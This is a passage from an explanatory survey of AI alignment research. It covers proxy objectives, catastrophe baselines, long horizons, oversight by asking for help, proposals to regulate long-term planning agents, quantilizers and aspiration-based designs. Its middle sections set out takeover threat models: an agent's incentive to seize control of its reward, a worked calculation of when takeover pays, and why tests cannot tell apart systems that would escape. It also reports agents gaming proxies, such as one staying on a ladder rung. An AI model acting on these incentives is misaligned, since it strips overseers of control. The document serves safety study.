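They also replace the random-goal baseline, calling their earlier version "problematic" because it depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. For example, if the superintelligent robot's score depends only on what its cameras see, the easiest way to a perfect score might be to print the best possible picture and hang it in front of them. The robot might then take over the world to protect the picture, or it might do nothing else. Whether a random goal is catastrophic depends on which it would do, and we shouldn't have to settle that to define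 catastrophe.

Their replacement, *orthogonal value*, is the expected true value of a history of the world drawn from the simplest possible probability distribution, the one with the shortest computer program. The definition doesn't involve a system with a goal, and the history is drawn without regard to what people want.

The paper explains this with Minecraft, a computer game where players build things from blocks. In its example, a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A program that fills every cell at random needs only 12 symbols by the paper's count. Running it would almost certainly destroy the city and leave no houses or parks. It would also produce none of the giant spider-shaped buildings that a designer with a phobia might dread and a malicious system would build, because a 12-symbol program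 is too short to describe either kind of building.

The argument is informal and depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological but leave open whether there is a deeper reason why very simple states of the world are rarely desirable.

The new baselines also provide a scale for how bad a result is. A result is η-catastrophic if it loses at least a fraction η of the gap between the no-deployment baseline and orthogonal value. This η is a share of a gap, whereas the floor in Cross and colleagues' theorems is a fixed level of true value. In a small worked example, people gradually move the state of a 48-by-48 grid towards the square they like best. The no-deployment baseline is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so a system that reduced the total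 to 3.9 would lose half the value people would have had without it. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good position they had already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. A robot that knocks over a vase would score just below the baseline, which is harmful but not catastrophic.

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of each other and unrelated to how attainable the outcomes are. Under these assumptions, pursuing a random goal does exactly as well on average as drawing an outcome blindly, so the change of definition doesn't affect the random-goal figure. The two definitions give different figures only when the assumptions fail, as they probably do in the real world.

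Other researchers don't seem to have published a reply to the theorems, so this revision is the most direct criticism of the March paper so far.

### Goldilocks' Law

Theorems 1 and 2 concern a system that knows everything about its environment and always chooses the best action for its objective, which no existing system does. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern AI developers produce, but a trained system may not pursue the objective it was trained on. Developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters fixed. Some researchers fear that such systems still behave as if they were maximising an objective. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when such systems are safe.

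Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. The system starts by giving equal probability to all the ways of behaving that look equally good to an ignorant designer. It then uses the Boltzmann rule to shift probability towards those with higher expected proxy scores. For any information budget, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and a level of optimisation power at which the system beats the do-nothing baseline. The theorem assumes that the numbers of outcomes and ways of behaving are finite, and that the ways of behaving that look equally good sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing between them would gain nothing.

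The proof builds a suitable proxy by multiplying true value by a small number and adding random noise. Making the number smaller reduces the information in the proxy to as little as one likes. When optimisation power k is zero, expected true value increases with k at a rate of

the small number × the average variance of true value among the starting behaviours

This is always positive, so the first small amount of optimisation helps.

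Even the right limit on capabilities may not help much. Suppose there are two ways of behaving, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the designer doesn't know which is which. The do-nothing baseline is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. If the small number is also 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, expected true value initially rises by about 0.0001 per unit of k and is still below 0.5001 at k = 1. The theorem guarantees only that the gain is more than zero, although Marklund and colleagues write that the right limit on capabilities yields valuable outcomes.

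The result also doesn't apply to every proxy. The noise in the proof is unrelated to true value, so the errors cancel out on average. If the designer instead multiplied true value by a small negative number, the proxy would carry just as much information, but the first bit of optimisation would do harm. Whether gentle optimisation helps therefore depends on whether the proxy and true value tend to rise and fall together across the system's ordinary behaviour, not on how much information the proxy carries.

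Developers may be able to check that, because they can observe ordinary behaviour. Gans's chatbot proxy would pass, with a correlation of 0.88 across the three answers, and optimising it did help at first. But Theorem 3 doesn't estimate how far the improvement continues. A utility company could learn from the theorem that a coding agent kept close to existing practice might run the grid slightly better than today, but not how much freedom it could safely give the agent.

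### Asking once the options are known

Limiting a system's capabilities also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the system is running. The designers could give feedback on what they see it do, or the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. It could also learn from the environment, which already reflects some of what people want.

The contingency plan suggests why this might help so much. The plan is so long because the proxy has to be specified before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. In the simplified proof, suppose that the system first finds out which of the million groups it can reach and then asks only about that one. With a threshold of 0.5 and a random-goal term of 0.01, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The grid's operators would have to look at a proposal to loosen the safety limits and reject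 it, rather than foresee every way of faking a low outage count.

For this to work, the system has to ask before it does anything irreversible and describe its plans honestly, in a form the operators can judge. A system that maximises its current proxy has little reason to do any of this when the operators are likely to refuse. Marklund and colleagues don't prove that updating the proxy would avert catastrophe, and they leave the conditions under which it could as an open problem.

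## Decision makers with long horizons or large effects

If the power-grid agent had to ask its operators before every irreversible step, it would have to keep asking for as long as it ran, but the models so far reduce all of those decisions to one choice with one outcome. They leave out how long a system has to exploit an error in its goal, how many chances it has to make a fatal mistake, and how many people a single mistake can harm.

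### When a means becomes the goal

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a common kind of error, in which a proxy rewards a means to what people want as if it were an end. In the paper's example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. It might conclude that she likes vegetables, although she can't stand them and eats them only for her health. The assistant would then cook more vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

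Their model has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to leave, which takes it to the means with probability ε |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or move to the goal |
| Goal | M | Return to the common state |

People want the highest average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, an agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one in the means state and one in the goal state. It gets 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

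Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives 1 point for each step at the means. The intended behaviour earns 21 proxy points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means earns 1 a step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to go to the means and stay there forever. True reward is then −1 a step, the lowest average any policy can produce. People would be better off with an agent that did nothing, since it would stay in the common state and get 0.

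The agent can collect the 20 points only about once every hundred steps, so one point per step for staying in the means is worth more. At these settings, any proxy reward above about 0.198 for the means is enough to keep the agent there. If the wait in the common state averaged less than 19 steps, a reward of 1 would do no harm. The harm therefore depends on a valuable goal that the agent can't revisit often and an unpleasant means where it can stay as long as it likes.

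Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. The agent, which had learned its reward from human feedback, stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist treating people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often recover by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A therapist rewarded for each short success could keep its patients at one minute, because cured patients leave and bring it no more reward. A decent provider would notice and fix this, but the therapist might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

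### How the error gets into the proxy

People's choices depend on what they expect to happen next as well as what they enjoy now. In the numerical example, if we count all the rewards that follow, being at the means is worth about 18.6 points more than being in the common state, and being at the goal about 19.8 points more. Someone comparing short clips of the agent's behaviour could therefore reasonably rate the means almost as highly as the goal.

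A standard method of learning rewards from choices treats these ratings as immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited single-step comparisons, the learned proxy ranks states by their prospects rather than their rewards. In the three-state model with ε = 0.01, this makes the agent stay at the means whenever M is above about 1.01.

Longer clips would give a mixture of rewards and prospects. For any fixed share of prospects in the mixture, however small, the agent still gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent gets stuck only if the share is above about 6%.

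Designers can sometimes reward progress safely. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In a simple version, the agent gains a point when it reaches the means to its goal and loses the point when it leaves, so it earns nothing by waiting there. In a 1998 experiment, an agent steering a bicycle earned rewards for getting closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles around it. If it had lost those rewards when it moved away, it would have gained nothing by circling. But designers can use this method only if they know which part of the reward is for progress, and a proxy learned from choices doesn't separate that part from the rest.

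The theorem about slight errors applies only to this three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in more complex environments, but they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind.

### The same goal over a longer time

The effect of the horizon is clearest when the agent starts at the means and knows that its run will last exactly T steps. It earns the most proxy reward by waiting at the means for T − 1 steps and moving to the goal for the last one. Its true total is then 20 − (T − 1) = 21 − T, for T ≥ 2. The table compares this with the best possible behaviour, which starts by moving to the goal.

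| Steps in the run | Proxy total of the waiting agent | True total of the waiting agent | Expected true total of the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 29 | 11 | 20 |
| 21 | 40 | 0 | 22 |
| 100 | 119 | −79 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,019 | −979 | 205 |

Every row has the same proxy, with the same error, and a perfect optimiser. The error does no harm over two steps but cancels the whole benefit over 21. A developer who tested the agent only on short runs would see no sign of the problem.

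A short horizon protects people less well if it moves forward with each step. Suppose the agent plans three steps ahead, takes one step and then plans again. At the means, its best plan is to wait one step and then move to the goal, which earns 1 + 1 + 20 = 22 proxy points, against 21 for moving at once. So it waits, faces the same choice again, and waits again. It never reaches the goal, even though none of its plans has it wait more than one step. An agent that planned only two steps ahead would move to the goal immediately and behave as people intended.

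The damage in this model builds up slowly, and people can reverse it. Someone who notices the problem after 50 steps has lost 50 points, but can still send the agent to the goal. This is much less worrying than an error that nobody can undo.

### Small risks, taken often

If each decision carries a one-in-a-million chance of irreparable disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster over n decisions is 0.999999ⁿ.

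| Decisions | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A system that makes a thousand decisions a second makes a million in about 17 minutes. To keep the total risk over those million decisions to 1%, the risk of each would have to be about one in 100 million.

Testing for such small risks is difficult. If the true risk of disaster were three in a million per decision, a system would still have about a 5% chance of completing a million tests without one. It would then have about a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster in its next million decisions.

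These figures assume that the risk stays the same after each safe decision. If the system instead has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal flaw, and any such flaw would appear immediately, the total risk stays at one in a million however long the system runs. Real risks probably fall between these two cases. A good record is some evidence that a system is safe, but it is weaker evidence when the system's circumstances or abilities change.

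*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that faces a new risk in every round. The system's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, which is its chance of getting through all of them. Most guarantees in learning theory assume that a system can recover from its mistakes and can therefore learn by trying everything, but a system that learns this way will soon make a fatal mistake if some mistakes are fatal.

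A falling average risk isn't enough to avoid disaster either. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. After a million rounds, the average risk per round is about 13 in a million, but the chance of having avoided disaster is about one in a million. If the risks fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of avoiding disaster never drops below one half. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total extra risk, not just the average, to shrink towards zero.

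Plaut and colleagues let the system ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in general, any method must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a system could learn if mistakes weren't fatal, they give a method that asks less and less often and, over time, does almost as well as the mentor. The basic idea, explained in the follow-up paper, is to act alone in situations that resemble ones the mentor has already dealt with and ask about the rest.

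This supports the suggestion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a running system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but the method relies on a mentor who knows which actions are safe. An experienced engineer could judge a change to the grid's safety limits, but perhaps nobody could judge a plan that depends on science only the system understands.

### When mistakes are cheap

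In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) isolates the alignment problem that remains when no small number of decisions matters much. In this low-stakes setting, people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period, and they can collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. The setting therefore excludes systems that could quickly seize control of resources or corrupt their own training.

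Unfamiliar situations are much less dangerous in this setting. A system may behave badly when the world changes, but developers can retrain it on the new cases, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every difficult decision before they release the system.

Christiano's formal version aims to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, below a constant multiple of

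ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose the constant is 1 and T is a million. If k is 10, the average loss per decision is at most 1% of ρ. If k is 1,000, the limit on the average loss is ρ, which is already the largest possible loss, so the limit guarantees nothing. If a single decision could kill everyone, ρ is the value of the whole future, and no realistic amount of retraining makes the limit useful.

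The argument assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. Christiano also notes that the proof applies to simple, bowl-shaped training problems but not to neural networks, although he expects the networks to behave similarly.

The agent stuck at the means shows why the scoring matters. Its stakes are low, since it loses only one point per step and can always move on. But retraining it on the same proxy would only make it better at staying where it is, so someone has to notice that the proxy is wrong.

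The low-stakes setting doesn't guarantee a tolerable future either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. That world could still deteriorate gradually if people couldn't understand what AI systems were doing.

Existing techniques don't yet seem good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved, though one later reader thought they were. The small chatbot lost nearly all its factual accuracy while its average quality score held up. Its developers could easily replace it, but only after someone had thought to test its accuracy.

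### One mistake that reaches everyone

Two systems can have the same expected harm but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose eight billion people each consult an AI doctor that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each patient, independently of the others. About 8,000 people will die, and the chance that everyone dies is practically zero. Now suppose a second system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people at once, which would leave nobody to learn from the disaster. Its expected number of deaths is also 8,000.

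The AI doctor could cause thousands of separate deaths without reaching California's threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident, while a failure of the second system would exceed it. The AI doctor's harm resembles Christiano's setting because people can count the deaths and withdraw the system. The second system would appear to work perfectly until the disaster.

The two cases also become more alike if the doctor's patients share a hidden weakness. If every copy of the doctor recommended the same contaminated vaccine, millions of apparently separate decisions would amount to one decision affecting millions of patients.

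### What a model of extinction needs

None of these calculations explains how an AI system would come to kill everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would have to contain to help explain this. They examine the limit claim discussed earlier, that almost any goal would lead to extinction if a system pursued it far enough, but take no position on whether it is true.

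To explain their method, they imagine that Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can help settle the disagreement even if it gets many details wrong, but it must include the Moon's motion.

Their argument that a powerful AI system would cause human extinction has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. Second, a system with a wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill people, who depend on those surroundings and might also try to stop the system. Fourth, restrictions on what the system may do would fail if it were powerful enough.

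They illustrate the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to carry out its plans, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, or rub out the chalk. It could also use a trick its designers had never imagined, such as a way to manipulate people that works as reliably as hacking a computer.

They derive four conditions from this argument and add a fifth, general one, that the modeller must have tried to represent the real problem with reasonable accuracy. The table applies all five to models from this and earlier sections. The judgements in the last three columns are not from the paper.

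| Condition | Three-state agent | Happiness and beauty | The million-bit information model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller tried to describe the real risk accurately | No, it isolates one error | No, it isolates one omission | Partly |
| The things people care about are not basic parts of the model | No, the goal is a state | No, happiness is a number | Arguably, since no short rule identifies good outcomes |
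| The system can alter or dismantle almost anything | No | Partly, it can give up beauty for happiness | The model doesn't describe how outcomes come about |
| Human extinction is a possible outcome | No | Only by giving a low score that name | Only by giving an outcome that name |
| The system has some way round restrictions | No | No | Partly, since designers don't know what will be attainable |

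A model meets the last condition if it has any one of four features: other agents that respond to the system, a way for the system to copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the world the system can change, or facts about that world that the system's designers don't know.

None of these simple models passes. Even if we called the lowest possible level of beauty "extinction", nothing in Neth's model would explain why people had died or what they had done to prevent it. The models are still useful for studying how a flawed goal causes losses, which is what their inventors designed them for.

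### Is extinction risk invisible to science?

For rigorous theory, Kovarik and colleagues separately require that a team of outstanding experts could find nearly optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are nearly optimal. The real world meets the other five conditions but not this one, while toy models usually do the reverse. Each of the five seems to make a model harder to analyse, so a model that met them all might be too complicated for proofs.

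Nobody should test whether an AI system would cause extinction by putting it in a position to do so, and even less direct experiments may require building ever more powerful systems. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether AI could cause extinction.

They are right that no single model or experiment is likely to settle the matter. They also have the impression that a complete model would be difficult, but they don't prove it. Simple rules can produce surprisingly rich worlds. As they note, patterns can copy themselves in the Game of Life, where a few rules decide which squares on a grid are alive. Finding the best strategy in such a world may be hopeless, but researchers can still learn something about it.

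Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers could study parts of the question separately. They can test whether a system tries to disable its monitoring, whether it can copy itself to another computer, or how easily it persuades people, without anyone dying. Scientists study nuclear winter in much the same way, by combining what they know about fires, smoke and climate.

The comparison with smoke is limited because an AI system might behave differently when it knows it is in a laboratory. Results on individual steps of the extinction argument can show that one fails, which would be reassuring, or that several hold for present systems. These results are weaker evidence about how a far more capable system would act when it had a real chance of taking control.

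### The case against building long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) respond to this uncertainty by proposing a ban on building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. These are algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The article also argues that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build such agents.

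The reasoning is clearest for a system that developers train to maximise its reward. People may withhold the reward, so a capable system has an incentive to take away their control of it. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, the lead author, argued that advanced agents of this kind will be very good at maximising reward, and that maximising reward requires removing anything that threatens it. Since the chance of an interruption is never quite zero, the agent always has some reason to gain more control.

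The strength of this incentive depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and has a one-in-10,000 chance at each step of being switched off permanently. It could remove this risk by spending 100 steps taking control, earning nothing during that time. If its horizon is shorter than about 1,450 steps, taking control lowers its expected score. If its horizon is 100,000 steps, it can expect about 10,000 points without taking control and 99,900 with it.

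This example assumes that the takeover is certain to work. In earlier research, Cohen and others set out more careful assumptions under which an agent would probably try to control its own reward. These include that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, that it can experiment with what it observes without giving up much, and that a successful takeover is possible. Cohen thinks some long-term planners could be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those or tell them apart from dangerous ones.

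Tests can't easily distinguish systems that would escape from those that wouldn't, because a test must either give a system a real opportunity to escape or trick it into thinking it has one. Cohen expects tricks to work until a system recognises them, after which it has every reason to behave well until its release. Years of successful tests on weaker systems would be little evidence of how the first system able to recognise the tricks would behave once released.

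He would exempt some systems. Pure imitators of human behaviour could be exempt because he thinks they would achieve little more than the people they copied. He has also designed an agent that stays in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It might understand the outside world perfectly but would gain nothing by changing it. It would be much less attractive to a business because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

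### Where would the line be?

A law against dangerous long-term planners needs a test for both "dangerous" and "long-term planner". A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no agreed definition even of an "agent" and instead described characteristics that systems can have to varying degrees. Cohen accepts that a ban would catch some harmless systems. He hopes better research will make the boundary more precise, but doesn't think governments can wait for that research.

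The exemption for imitators is also open to dispute. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a system which only imitates human goals and thinking could still outperform people, because it can communicate faster and run many copies at once. With ordinary human flaws and a wish to survive, it might be dangerous. A perfect imitation of one person is probably no more dangerous than that person, but a million copies working together would have more reach than any person.

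Cohen and colleagues proposed judging a system's capability by whether the resources used to train it could be enough to produce dangerous abilities. In the interview, Cohen suggested counting the arithmetic operations used in training, which he called a crude measure. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

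Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, supports the aim but thinks this measure misses too much. Newer systems get much of their planning ability from computation they do after training, while working on a task. Counting that computation would be difficult, because a system can save its results for later, share a task with other systems, or keep learning as it works.

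He proposes to limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum sequence length and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Once there was enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very little risk, regulators could allow T. A limit on actions has the practical advantage that an agent can count them, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the world.

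This might work when harm grows gradually, as it does with the three-state agent. With a fixed run length, that agent's true total falls by exactly one point for each extra step, so a regulator who measured true reward and extended the limit gradually would see the decline and stop in time. But an agent that needed 500 actions to take control might behave perfectly at every limit up to 499. Osogami mentions that an agent could act harmlessly until a particular date, and the same reasoning applies to a number of actions.

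Limiting the number of actions also doesn't limit the horizon. An agent allowed only ten actions could still choose them for their effects twenty years later, and one of those actions might be to start another agent. Osogami proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He presents the limit as a starting point, not a full answer to existential risk.

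Cohen (2026) returned to the subject in a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, concerned that AI companies may be heading towards systems with this incentive. He described several remedies, including having systems imitate humans, care only about the near future, or use *pessimism*, which means judging each action by the worst of the plausible hypotheses about its results. All of them seem to make a system less capable, so a company or country that adopted them could fall behind one that didn't. He concluded that avoiding a race to the bottom will probably take international coordination.

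## Systems that aim for a range instead of a maximum

Cohen's remedies change what a system imitates, how far ahead it looks or how cautiously it predicts. Developers can also give the system a goal it can complete. If people could tolerate many outcomes, developers can ask for any one of them instead of the best.

The economist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in the 1950s and called it *satisficing*. People rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they decide what is good enough and accept an option that meets that standard. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer above a price they chose beforehand.

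A satisficing AI system may take any option that meets its target. Suppose the operators of the power grid ask their agent to keep expected outages below ten a year. The agent could improve the maintenance schedule. It could also build another system that minimises outages and give it control of the grid, and that system might loosen the safety limits. Both plans meet the target. Armstrong objects that a satisficer may build a maximiser, or turn itself into one, because maximising is an effective way to reach almost any target.

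The level of the threshold also matters, because a threshold removes the pressure to game a measure only for those who can reach it honestly. A comment on *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If every extra point earns more money, all of them have a reason to teach to the test. If they instead earn a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, good teachers who expect to pass anyway can teach properly, but weak teachers still have a reason to cheat.

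### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise version of satisficing called a *quantilizer*. It works as follows:

1. Start with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour, such as that of a competent person doing the job.
2. Rank the actions by their expected proxy score.
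3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1%, the system acts as a person would on the best 1% of their days, as measured by the proxy, while with q = 100% it imitates the base distribution.

The safety guarantee follows from step 4. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so the system divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. The other actions get a probability of zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If every action has some hidden cost of zero or more, then

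expected cost = sum of (new probability × cost) ≤ sum of (base probability ÷ q × cost) = base expected cost ÷ q

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% of actions multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. These bounds hold however wrong the proxy is, because the proxy doesn't appear in the calculation.

Gans's three chatbot answers show the bound at work. The proxy ranks the hack first, the good answer second and the fair answer third.

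| Fraction q | Probability of good | Probability of fair | Probability of hack | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At q = 50%, the quantilizer does slightly better than the Boltzmann rule's best result of 0.86. But a small enough q leads to the hack, just as a large k did.

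Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score possible for a given limit on expected harm, when people know only that the base has a low expected harm. They have to assume that the hidden harm could fall on whichever action a system favours most, so they can limit it only by capping how much more likely the system makes any action than the base does. A system scores highest under that cap by raising the probability of the top-ranked actions to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

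The usual KL penalty doesn't cap how much a system can raise the probability of an error. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a system could produce million-point errors once in 100,000 tries with almost no penalty, although their original probability was about one in 10^18. A quantilizer with q = 1% could raise that probability to at most one in 10^16.

A comment on *Explained simply: Quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to sample several actions from the base and take the best. This is the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues tested. An action can win only if it appears among the n samples, so the method multiplies its probability by at most n. Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1%.

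### What the guarantee needs

A quantilizer needs a safe base. At the railway junction that Cross and colleagues describe, setting the two switches at random causes a crash a quarter of the time. A quantilizer with that base and q = 25% causes a crash every time, because the crash scores highest on the proxy. If the base is instead the behaviour of human signallers who cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with the same q causes at most four crashes per million decisions on average.

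Cross and colleagues say their theorems are a reason to limit optimisation with designs such as quantilizers instead of relying only on tests before release. The two protections work well together because a quantilizer limits a risk that tests can miss. Random tests tend to miss a spike that covers a millionth of the possibilities, but a quantilizer with q = 1% drawing from the same possibilities would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing from it each time.

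A safe base also offers some protection against Armstrong's objection. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base. If an ordinary employee would do it once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do it at most once in 10 million. The protection is weaker when the system's job is AI research, because building stronger optimisers may be a normal part of that work.

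Even a safe base protects people only for a limited number of decisions. Suppose ordinary behaviour carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster per decision. With q = 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000, so up to one disaster is expected over 10,000 decisions. The people whose behaviour supplied the base would have had about a 1% chance of causing a disaster over the same number of decisions.

That calculation assumes that each decision carries a separate risk. If a disaster takes 20 steps, each harmless alone, and the system quantilizes every step with q = 10%, the probability of the whole sequence could rise by a factor of up to 10^20. A system could gradually take control through actions that a person might plausibly have taken one at a time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

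A system could instead quantilize once, over plans for a whole year. The cap of 1/q then covers everything the system does that year, but most of the benefit disappears. Suppose daily results vary independently along a normal curve. Choosing from the top 1% of actions every day gives results about 2.7 standard deviations above average each day. If the system chooses from the top 1% of whole years, the daily average is only about 0.14 standard deviations above normal, because good and bad days largely cancel out over a year.

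The bound also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so ordinary actions can't have hidden benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. For example, an engineer might carry out a safety check on half of all jobs. The check has a hidden benefit of 10, and skipping it has a hidden cost of 10, so the average hidden cost is zero. Because checks take time and so lower the proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 50% could skip the check on every job. It would then incur a hidden cost of 10 each time, even though the bound, which is the average hidden cost divided by q, is zero.

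Carey shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a known limit. If hidden costs are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either plain optimisation or plain imitation, depending on the numbers. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that this last case fits a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could affect the whole future for better or worse. Quantilizing looks more suitable for a narrow task where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

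### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base. In each, the proxy differed from what the designer wanted. A car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, and the designer disapproved of a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers.

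Systems trained only to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three tasks and did badly by the designer's standard. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than these systems in every task.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In hopping, a quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat imitation, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. Carey had 3,835 recordings of hopping, so the top 1% was only about 38 of them. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, yet the best results came from hopping. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer, and that they learned from a sample of human play rather than the full base distribution.

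In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a supporter of a related design, risk-averse AI, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A risk-averse AI still maximises expected utility, but each further gain adds less utility than the last, so gambling for a huge prize is less attractive.

### Passing a range from step to step

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. *Aspiration-based* systems instead aim for a stated range and gain nothing by exceeding it. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed such systems with colleagues. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. The range can cover several quantities without anyone having to combine them into a single score.

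A range for the final result doesn't specify what a system should do at each step. *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* explains a solution to this problem with a robot that goes shopping for apples. The market sells them in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. The robot always reaches the market before closing time if it walks, but only two times in three if it takes public transport.

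| Choice at home | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest expected number of apples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot should bring back 2.5 apples on average. This is within the range for public transport, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot takes public transport and arrives in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It meets this by buying two packs with 25% probability and one pack otherwise. If it arrives too late, it gets nothing. The chance of arriving in time is two thirds, so the overall average is two thirds of 3.75, or 2.5.

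The robot could also meet the target by mixing choices that miss it in opposite directions. It could walk to the market and buy one pack five times out of six, and stay at home the sixth time.

Dima and colleagues use a range instead of a single target. After each step, the system shifts the range to suit the new situation and shrinks it if part of it is no longer achievable. If the robot should bring back between 2 and 3 apples on average, its range becomes 3.25 to 4.25 when it reaches the market and shrinks to zero apples if it misses the market. At the market, it can buy two packs with any probability between about 8% and 42%. The overall average then lies between 2.17 and 2.83, inside the original range.

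They prove that this works whenever the original range is achievable and the system's model of the world is correct. The proof covers models with finitely many states, where the system never returns to a state it has left. The same calculation works for several quantities, with geometric shapes in place of intervals.

### What can still go wrong inside the range

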